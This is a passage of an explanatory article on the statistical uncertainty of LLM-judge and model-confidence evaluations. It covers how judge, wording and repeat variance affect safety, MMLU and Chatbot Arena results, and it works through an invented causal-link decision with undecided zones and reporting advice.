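The judge term covers differences in how strict judges are overall, and the item × judge term covers their disagreements about particular items. Extra repeats reduce only the last term, which is already small when N is large.

Messing estimates these terms by having every judge score every item under every wording, several times and at several temperatures. A statistical model then separates the sources of variation and predicts the error of smaller designs.

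The safety application uses AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Four models gave 141 usable replies to 36 prompts about hazards such as self-harm and violent crime. Three judge models rated each reply as safe or unsafe, and rated 94 per cent as safe overall. Differences between judges contributed 43.8 per cent of the variance of the average, item × judge disagreements 16.7 per cent and wording × judge effects 12.4 per cent. Repeats and wording on its own each contributed less than 0.5 per cent.

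Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 per cent but take nine times as many calls. The full design, with five wordings, three judges and eight repeats, takes 120 times as many calls as the simplest design and reduces the standard error by only a further 5 per cent. Making nine calls per reply with one judge and one wording would not reduce the largest sources of variation.

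The results differ for MMLU exam questions, which have an answer key and so need no judge. Messing gave three models 200 of these questions, each in four wordings. Differences between questions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance, and all the wording terms together for 2.7 per cent. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a design that added questions first and then wordings.

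For the ideology application, an earlier version of Messing's paper reports two ways that three judges scored 150 items made from models' replies on political topics. When the judges rated replies from 1 to 5, differences between the items made up 72 per cent of the variance. When they chose between two replies, A and B, they chose A in 34 per cent of cases on average, but this was not typical of any one judge. One chose A in 5 to 15 per cent of cases depending on the settings, another in 22 to 34 per cent and the third in 55 to 71 per cent.

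In the safety and ideology applications, Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than the corrected ones. If the corrected errors are right and the estimates follow a bell curve, a 95 per cent interval based on the usual errors would contain the target only 44 to 64 per cent of the time.

### Why more data can make an interval worse

The coverage of an interval is how often it would contain the target value if someone repeated the whole study many times. The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 × s/√N on each side of the average, where s is the standard deviation of the item scores. Let c be the standard deviation that comes from having picked one wording and one judge. The actual standard error is then

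√(s²/N + c²)

and, for bell-shaped errors, the coverage is

2Φ( 1.96 × (s/√N) / √(s²/N + c²) ) − 1

As N grows, s/√N shrinks towards zero but c stays the same. The interval closes in on the average for one wording and one judge, which can be some way from the target. With s = 0.4 and c = 0.03, the formula gives:

| Items | Counted error | Actual error | Coverage of the "95 per cent" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
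| 100 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 88% |
| 400 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 72% |
| 1,600 | 0.010 | 0.032 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.030 | 20% |

Messing shows the same decline with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. Three judge models scored 4,676 of these matches under five wordings. Intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches but only 78 per cent with 2,000. If each match counts as 0 or 1, the formula shows that a c of just 1.4 percentage points would explain this decline. With the same c, coverage would drop to about 49 per cent at 10,000 matches.

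The corrected intervals kept their coverage at or above 95 per cent, but the test was easy because they were wider than the target required. They allow for new judges and wordings, while the target was the average over the same three judges and five wordings. For judges outside the panel, the intervals may be too narrow. Messing's formula divides the squared differences between judges by three instead of two, which makes the estimated variance for new judges a third too small on average. Three judges are also too few to estimate precisely how much judges differ.

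Rankings have the same problem. Messing considers a developer who enters 27 versions of a model and publishes only the best score, as reportedly happened with Llama 4. On the 4,676 matches, luck alone would add about 45 points to the best version's Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) with human votes, and 56 with a single model judge and one prompt wording. With 3,464 votes per model, the projected gain falls to 10 points for human votes but only to 41 for the single judge. Averaging three judges and five wordings would reduce that 41 to 7.

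Some published intervals account for even less variation than usual. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on 89 computer tasks, bases its intervals on reruns of the same tasks, a practice that both Wang and Messing criticise. These intervals do not overlap for 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the effect of the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Changing the harness shifted individual models' scores relative to the others with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. This alone makes the difference between two models tested under one harness uncertain by nearly 10 points in either direction.

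### Is it noise or a different question?

A critic could object that none of this variation is noise, because using a stricter judge changes the standard and rewording the prompt slightly changes the question. On this view, averaging the results combines several clear answers into one that doesn't answer any of the questions posed.

One case in Messing's MMLU test supports the objection. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many of the replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7 to 70 per cent. Messing excluded this wording because variants must keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. The rule is sensible, but it makes the measured effect of wording depend heavily on which variants a researcher accepts as equivalent.

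The best reply to the objection is that the conclusion determines what counts as noise. The safety result could support any of these claims, each of which needs more variation in the study than the one before:

| Claim | What the study has to vary |
|---|---|
| This judge, with this prompt, rates 94% of these replies as safe | Repeats |
| It would rate 94% of similar replies as safe | Also the replies |
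| It would do so under any equivalent wording | Also the wording |
| Model judges in general would rate 94% as safe | Also the judge |
| 94% of such replies are safe | Also needs a check against human labels |

A company that will always use one judge and one prompt can stop at the second row. Published safety scores are usually presented as if they belonged in the last row, and a reader would be surprised to learn that another judge would have given different scores.

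Results on Chatbot Arena offer some evidence that the variation is at least partly error. Averaging over judges and wordings raised agreement with the human voters from 67.0 to 72.5 per cent when the judges gave ratings, and from 68.3 to 69.6 per cent when they chose between replies. (The paper's abstract gives a larger gain of 7.9 points.) If each judge had been answering a different but equally valid question, there would be little reason to expect averaging to increase agreement with the human voters.

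Better judges may not solve the problem. The earlier version of Messing's paper compared three groups of three judges on 24 safety items. Item × judge disagreement made up 60.6 per cent of the variance for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 23.8 per cent for a group of mostly weaker models. Messing concludes that the strongest judges disagree more. But each percentage is a share of that group's own total variance, so the strongest group's share could also be higher because its other sources of variance were smaller. The sample of 24 items is also small.

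Averaging can't correct an error that all the judges share. Suppose 90 per cent of replies are safe, and every judge passes 95 per cent of the safe ones and 30 per cent of the unsafe ones. Each judge's score will be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 88.5 per cent, and adding judges won't change that. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes estimating the two pass rates from a human-labelled sample, using them to correct the score, and widening the confidence interval to account for the sample's limited size.

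### When the result is a single verdict

Wording and repeats can matter for a single confidence figure, even though their shares were small in the safety application. Those shares were small because the study averaged over 141 replies and many calls. A new wording may raise the scores of some replies and lower those of others, and these changes largely cancel in the average but not in the score of a single reply. Messing notes that the variation between repeats is also large for individual items, even though it nearly vanishes from the mean.

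A small standard error from repeating one prompt therefore applies only to that prompt, just as the results of the five queries in the causal-link study applied only to one written explanation.

Variation across wordings and judges can also help identify individual verdicts that are likely to be wrong. In another of Messing's tests, nine people and three judge models classified 50 replies about state institutions, with the models tested under 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature. For the third of replies on which verdicts varied least across these combinations, the models' verdicts always matched the human majority. Agreement fell to 78.6 per cent for the middle third and 54.6 per cent for the third that varied most. Each group has only about 17 replies, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop is large.

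## A sensitivity test worked through, from five queries to a reported decision

The data in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher has one written explanation of whether A affects B and asks a model five times for a yes/no verdict based on it, as Takayama and colleagues did. The rule forbids the link from A to B if the average probability of "yes" is below 0.05. The five queries return probabilities of 0.031, 0.042, 0.048, 0.060 and 0.074.

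### Step 1: repeat the query

The average is 0.051, so the rule leaves the link open. Three of the five queries would have forbidden it on their own.

The standard deviation is 0.0166 and the standard error is 0.0166/√5, or 0.0074. With the multiplier of 2.78 for five measurements, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.030 to 0.072. The cut-off is well inside that interval, so the decision is unresolved.

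More queries would narrow the interval. If the long-run average differs from the cut-off by d and single queries have standard deviation s, the interval's half-width shrinks to d after about

M = (1.96 × s / d)²

queries. For a gap of 0.001 this is roughly 1,060. Even then, the measured average has its own random error, so the interval would exclude the cut-off only about half the time. An 80 per cent chance takes twice as many queries:

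| Gap from the cut-off | Queries for a 50% chance of a clear result | Queries for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11 | 22 |
| 0.005 | 43 | 87 |
| 0.002 | 265 | 540 |
| 0.001 | 1,060 | 2,160 |

There seems to be little reason to run the queries in the last row, because the cut-off of 0.05 is a convention and nothing about the link depends on whether the model's long-run average is 0.050 or 0.051. A better rule has a third verdict, "undecided", for averages too close to the cut-off to classify.

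### Step 2: mark out an undecided zone on the logit scale

An interval calculated directly from probabilities can include impossible values. If five queries returned 0.002, 0.004, 0.006, 0.010 and 0.028, the method above would give an interval from −0.003 to 0.023.

The remedy is to work in log-odds, which can take any value. The researcher converts the average p to ln(p/(1−p)), divides its standard error by p(1−p), calculates the interval and converts its two ends back to probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1. For these five low values the interval is 0.003 to 0.036, and for the original five it is 0.034 to 0.076.

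This method uses the ordinary average of the probabilities, as the rule does. Averaging the five log-odds instead would give 0.049, and the rule would then forbid the link, so the researcher should choose which average to use before seeing any data.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) also sets its thresholds in log-odds, because probabilities cluster near 1, where log-odds still distinguish them. Computing log-odds from the two words' probabilities requires both, but a service may leave the less likely word off its list. The paper filled such gaps with a floor value. Replacing the floor values with the exact probabilities changed none of one model's 120 decisions and 1 of another's 33.

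Setting the undecided zone requires a standard error. The five original values give 0.15 in log-odds, while the curve fitted to GPT-4's answers in the causal-link study implies about 0.278 for an average of five. The larger figure is safer because, even if this link were as noisy as the curve suggests, five values this close together would still occur about one time in eight.

Call a link undecided if there is more than a 5 per cent chance that its long-run average is on the other side of the cut-off. For a bell curve, that covers everything within 1.645 standard errors. The cut-off of 0.05 has log-odds of −2.944, so the zone is −2.944 ± 1.645 × 0.278, or about 0.032 to 0.077 in probability. Four times as many queries halve its width in log-odds:

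| Queries per link | Standard error in log-odds | Undecided near 0.05 | Undecided near 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.278 | 0.032 to 0.077 | 0.923 to 0.968 |
| 20 | 0.139 | 0.040 to 0.062 | 0.938 to 0.960 |
| 100 | 0.062 | 0.045 to 0.055 | 0.945 to 0.955 |
| 500 | 0.028 | 0.048 to 0.052 | 0.948 to 0.952 |

A sensible plan is to send five queries for every link, send fifteen more for those in the zone, and then stop. Querying until the interval clears the cut-off is risky because each extra check is another chance to be misled. If the long-run average is exactly at the cut-off, a researcher who checks a 95 per cent interval at five evenly spaced points will see it exclude the cut-off at least once about 14 per cent of the time.

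The test may require few extra queries, because most verdicts are far from the zone. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) examined the yes-probabilities of three open models on two sets of mathematics problems and found that 68 to 96 per cent were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, depending on the model and the problems.

### What to do with an undecided link

Measurement science has long worked with limits of this kind. A guide to measurement uncertainty from ISO/IEC (2012) lets inspectors set acceptance limits that balance the risk of passing a bad item against the risk of rejecting a good one. The same reasoning can set the edge of the zone. Let e be the chance that the long-run average is above the cut-off, and suppose that wrongly forbidding a link is c times as costly as wrongly leaving it open. Forbidding has an expected cost of c × e and leaving the link open costs 1 − e, so the rule should forbid only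 when

e < 1 / (1 + c)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit is 0.05. The rule should forbid only values below about 0.036 if c is 9, and below 0.032 if c is 19.

Simply leaving undecided links open just moves the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.032, so the rule then treats 0.031 and 0.033 differently. The third verdict is useful only if it leads to further work, such as more queries, expert review, or running the later analysis both ways.

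Another option is to pass the doubtful cases to a second model, but the evidence for it is discouraging. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns only probabilities over permitted answers. Passing Jev's less confident verdicts to inexpensive language models raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The models tended to make the same mistakes. On Jev's most confident errors, 96 per cent of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's, compared with the 50 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

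A search that accepts weights does not need a cut-off. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) asks a model about each link several times and takes the share of replies that support it. The method pulls this share towards a baseline if the replies are uncertain, then uses the log-odds of the adjusted share as a score. Probabilities of 0.049 and 0.051 differ by only 0.04 in log-odds, so the score does not jump between them.

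### Step 3: redraw the explanation

So far, every query has used the same explanation. To include the variation between explanations, the researcher asks for K new ones and sends the final question M times with each. Let B be the variance between explanations and W the variance between queries that share one, both in log-odds. By the law of total variance, the variance of the overall average is

B/K + W/(KM)

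Suppose the standard deviation is 1.0 between explanations, which is a guess, and 0.6 within them, which is close to the estimate for GPT-4.

If the researcher queried one explanation 50 times, they would calculate a standard error of 0.6/√50, or 0.085. The real error is √(1.0 + 0.36/50), or 1.00, about twelve times as large. Querying ten explanations five times each also takes 50 final queries but reduces the real error to 0.33.

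| Explanations | Queries with each | Real standard error in log-odds | 95% interval around a measured 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.007 to 0.27 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.46 | 0.021 to 0.11 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.027 to 0.091 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.033 to 0.075 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.037 to 0.068 |

The last row has the smallest error but needs 50 explanations, and a few hundred words cost more than a single "yes". If writing one explanation costs as much as c final queries, then the total cost is K(c + M), and the error for a given budget is smallest at

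M = √(cW/B)

With c = 20 this comes to 2.7, so about three queries per explanation would be best. Two queries are enough to separate the two sources of variation. Half the squared difference between the two log-odds, averaged over the explanations, estimates W. Subtracting W/2 from the variance of the explanations' averages then estimates B. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) uses pairs of calls in the same way for right-or-wrong answers and stresses that the examples, not the calls, are the independent units.

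Tests of model accuracy show the same effect with real data. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems from templates, each of which produces many versions of one question. The standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 different templates and 9.2 points with ten versions each of ten templates. The ordinary 95 per cent interval stayed about the same width, so its coverage fell from 99 to 51 per cent.

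Survey statisticians describe this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

1 + (M − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. It was about 0.74 for Qiu's templates and is also 0.74 (1.0/1.36) in the invented example. The design effect in that example is 37 for one explanation queried 50 times and 3.9 for ten explanations queried five times each.

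Generating ten explanations for every link may be too expensive, but B cannot be estimated from a single one. Qiu's results suggest estimating the between-cluster variation on a small pilot and applying the estimate elsewhere. Based on a pilot of 15 questions, concentrating the problems on ten templates was predicted to multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured factor on other questions was 3.52. Those are medians over 20 random splits, and single predictions were off by up to 16 per cent. For causal links, a researcher could redraw the explanations for perhaps 15 links and use the resulting B for the rest, assuming that the amount of variation between explanations is similar across links.

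For the link from A to B, suppose the researcher collects ten explanations, including the original, and the average probabilities of "yes" are 0.012, 0.019, 0.025, 0.034, 0.041, 0.051, 0.066, 0.094, 0.140 and 0.228. Five would forbid the link and five would leave it open. The average is 0.071, with a standard error of 0.021. The interval, computed on the logit scale with a multiplier of 2.26 for ten measurements, runs from 0.035 to 0.137. The link is still undecided, but the most likely value has moved well away from 0.05.

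The type of average matters more here than it did with five queries. Averaging the ten log-odds would give 0.050, because the two highest explanations would have less weight. The rule still requires the ordinary average, which is 0.071.

### Step 4: vary the choices that repetition leaves alone

The researcher also chose a wording, a temperature, a cut-off and a day. Messing separates choices that stand for many equivalent ones from choices made on purpose. Wording is the first kind, so it makes sense to average over several wordings. Temperature and model are the second kind, so the results for each setting should appear side by side unless the researcher averages over several.

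The format of the answer can also reverse a decision. *Probability Contracts* (2026) describes a puzzle in which the correct probability of "yes" was 0.69. The rule was to answer if the model Jev gave a probability of at least 0.90, and otherwise to defer, at a loss of 0.10. When the question asked for the probability of an event, Jev's figure was below 0.90, so the decision was to defer. When the question offered a choice of answers, the figure was 0.13 higher and the decision was to answer "yes", with an expected loss of 0.31. This case was chosen to show how such a reversal works, not how often it happens.

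Changing the temperature affects the explanation and the final verdict in different ways, so it is better to vary the temperature separately for each. Testing other cut-offs requires no new queries, because each can be compared with the same interval. For the link from A to B, any cut-off between 0.035 and 0.137 leaves the link undecided. At 0.03 it would be open, and at 0.15 it would be forbidden.

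Sending two of the ten explanations per day for five days would include day-to-day variation without extra queries, but it would not show how much of the total variation came from differences between days. To find that out, the researcher can send the same explanations again on another day and compare the two sets of results with a permutation test, as Chauvin and colleagues did.

Testing every combination of three wordings, two temperatures, two days, ten explanations and five queries would take 600 calls for one link. Messing recommends a small pilot that crosses the choices likely to vary in practice, and found that one or two of them usually accounted for most of the variance. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, show how to estimate such variance components together in a single statistical model.

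The researcher should write down the main settings before looking at the results and report all the variants. Messing cites a re-analysis of studies that used language models to label data. Varying the model and prompt led to wrong conclusions for 31 per cent of the hypotheses, and someone deliberately choosing the settings could have reversed the direction of 68 per cent of the statistically significant effects.

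### Step 5: rerun the analysis with whole sets of decisions

A causal graph depends on many links at once. Suppose five of them have averages near the cut-off, each from five queries with one explanation. With a standard error of 0.278 in log-odds, these are the chances that the long-run average is on the other side, which would flip the decision:

| Measured average | Decision | Chance of a flip |
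|---|---|---|
| 0.033 | Forbidden | 0.06 |
| 0.038 | Forbidden | 0.15 |
| 0.051 | Open | 0.47 |
| 0.064 | Open | 0.17 |
| 0.072 | Open | 0.08 |

If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one decision flips is

1 − (0.94 × 0.85 × 0.53 × 0.83 × 0.92) = 0.68

So using the long-run averages would probably change at least one of the published constraints, although four of the five decisions look fairly safe on their own.

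The errors may be correlated, for example if all the queries reached the same server on the same afternoon. In the extreme case, one disturbance shifts all five log-odds by the same amount. The expected number of flips stays at 0.94, but flips tend to occur together. The chance of at least one flip falls slightly, to 62 per cent, while the chance that all three open links should have been forbidden rises from 0.7 per cent to 8 per cent. If all five averages had been on the same side of the cut-off, the chance of at least one flip would have fallen much further, to the chance that the most doubtful link flips.

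To find out whether any of this changes the conclusion, the researcher draws a new log-odds for every link from a bell curve around its measured value, applies the cut-offs, runs the search again and records the result. Repeating this a few hundred times gives the share of runs in which the conclusion changes. When only five links are in doubt, there are 32 possible sets of constraints, so the researcher can instead run the search on every set and weight each result by the probability of its set.

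Suppose the main finding is an arrow from A to C, and it disappears only if the search forbids both the 0.051 link and the 0.064 link. With independent errors, the probability of this is 0.47 × 0.17, or 8 per cent. With one shared disturbance, the 0.051 link flips whenever the 0.064 link does, so the probability is 17 per cent. The finding is much more stable than the set of constraints in either case. Correlation between the errors makes it less likely that any link flips, but roughly doubles the risk of losing the finding.

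These figures include only the variation between repeated queries. If explanations vary as much as in step 3 and each link has only one explanation, the chance that the link at 0.033 flips rises from 6 to 34 per cent. The draws should therefore use the larger standard error whenever the researcher has an estimate of it.

*CausalGuard* (2026) is a published method that carries a model's yes/no probabilities through to the final estimate. It draws many causal graphs, including each permitted link with the probability the language model gives it. It then removes links that the data don't support, estimates the effect of a treatment under each remaining graph and weights the graphs by how well they fit. The spread of the estimates is

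σ = √[ Σₖ wₖ (τₖ − τ̄)² ]

where τₖ is the estimated effect under graph k, wₖ is that graph's weight and τ̄ is the weighted average. The paper points out that very different graphs can lead to almost the same estimate, so σ can be small even if many links are uncertain.

CausalGuard's draws differ from those in step 5. CausalGuard treats a probability of 0.5 as an even chance that the link exists, so the link appears in about half the initial graphs even if every query returns 0.5. Step 5 tests only whether more queries would have changed the decision. CausalGuard's approach covers more of the uncertainty but depends more on the model's calibration, though the weighting by data can correct some of the model's mistakes.

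### Cautions for small samples

The usual 95 per cent interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent measurements follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated samples of 3 to 100 right-or-wrong answers. The intervals were too narrow, and even with 100 answers they contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time.

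If the conclusion changes in none of 20 reruns, the usual formula gives an interval of 0 to 0 per cent for how often it changes. The Wilson interval, one of the replacements that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, is 0 to 16 per cent, and their Bayesian alternative has almost the same upper end. If the conclusion changes in 16 of 200 reruns, the Wilson interval is 5 to 13 per cent.

The bootstrap, which resamples the measurements themselves, doesn't solve the problem, because five measurements contain too little information about how much a sixth might differ. Applied to the five original queries, it would give an interval of roughly 0.038 to 0.064, less than two thirds as wide as the one based on Student's t.

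With several explanations, the bootstrap can resample at one level or two. A cluster bootstrap draws whole explanations and keeps each one's queries together. A two-level bootstrap also resamples the queries within each explanation, which counts the variation between queries twice. Engineers at the jobs site Indeed compared the two methods in a simulation with 200 inputs and five runs of each. The 95 per cent intervals from the cluster bootstrap contained the true value 95.2 per cent of the time. Those from the two-level bootstrap contained it 98.9 per cent of the time and were about 30 per cent wider than necessary.

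That result depends on having many clusters. In Qiu's data, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was 97 per cent with 50 templates and 85 per cent with ten. On a set of programming tasks, it was 53 per cent when the tasks came from two code repositories and zero when they came from one. With ten explanations, it is safer to average the queries for each explanation and apply Student's t to the ten averages, as in step 3.

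*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to set a one-sided bound on an average of K probabilities. The bound assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it is very loose. At the 95 per cent level, the margin is √(ln 20 / (2K)), which is 0.55 for five queries. A margin of 0.01 would take about 15,000 queries. Like the other methods, this one requires independent queries to a model that doesn't change.

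### What to report

A reader needs the following details to check or repeat a decision based on a model's confidence:

- the exact model name, the provider and the dates of the queries
- the full prompts, the temperature, and whether the returned probabilities already include it
- which tokens counted as "yes" and "no", and how much probability went to other tokens
- the number of explanations and the number of queries with each
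- every individual probability, or at least the average, the standard deviation and the kind of average
- the standard error, whether it came from this link or from a pooled estimate, and the interval on the logit scale
- the cut-off, the reason for it, the limits of the undecided zone and what happened to the links inside it
- the results under other wordings, temperatures and days, including the unwelcome ones
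- how often the final conclusion changed in the reruns, and which sources of variation they included
- any check of the model's answers against known facts

A short report on the invented link could read: "Over ten explanations with five queries each, the average probability of 'yes' was 0.071 (95 per cent interval 0.035 to 0.137). The link from A to B is undecided at our cut-off of 0.05. We ran the search with the link open and with it forbidden. The arrow from A to C disappeared in 8 per cent of reruns that varied only the repeated queries, or 17 per cent if their errors were fully shared. We did not redraw the explanations for the other links, so the true figure may be higher."
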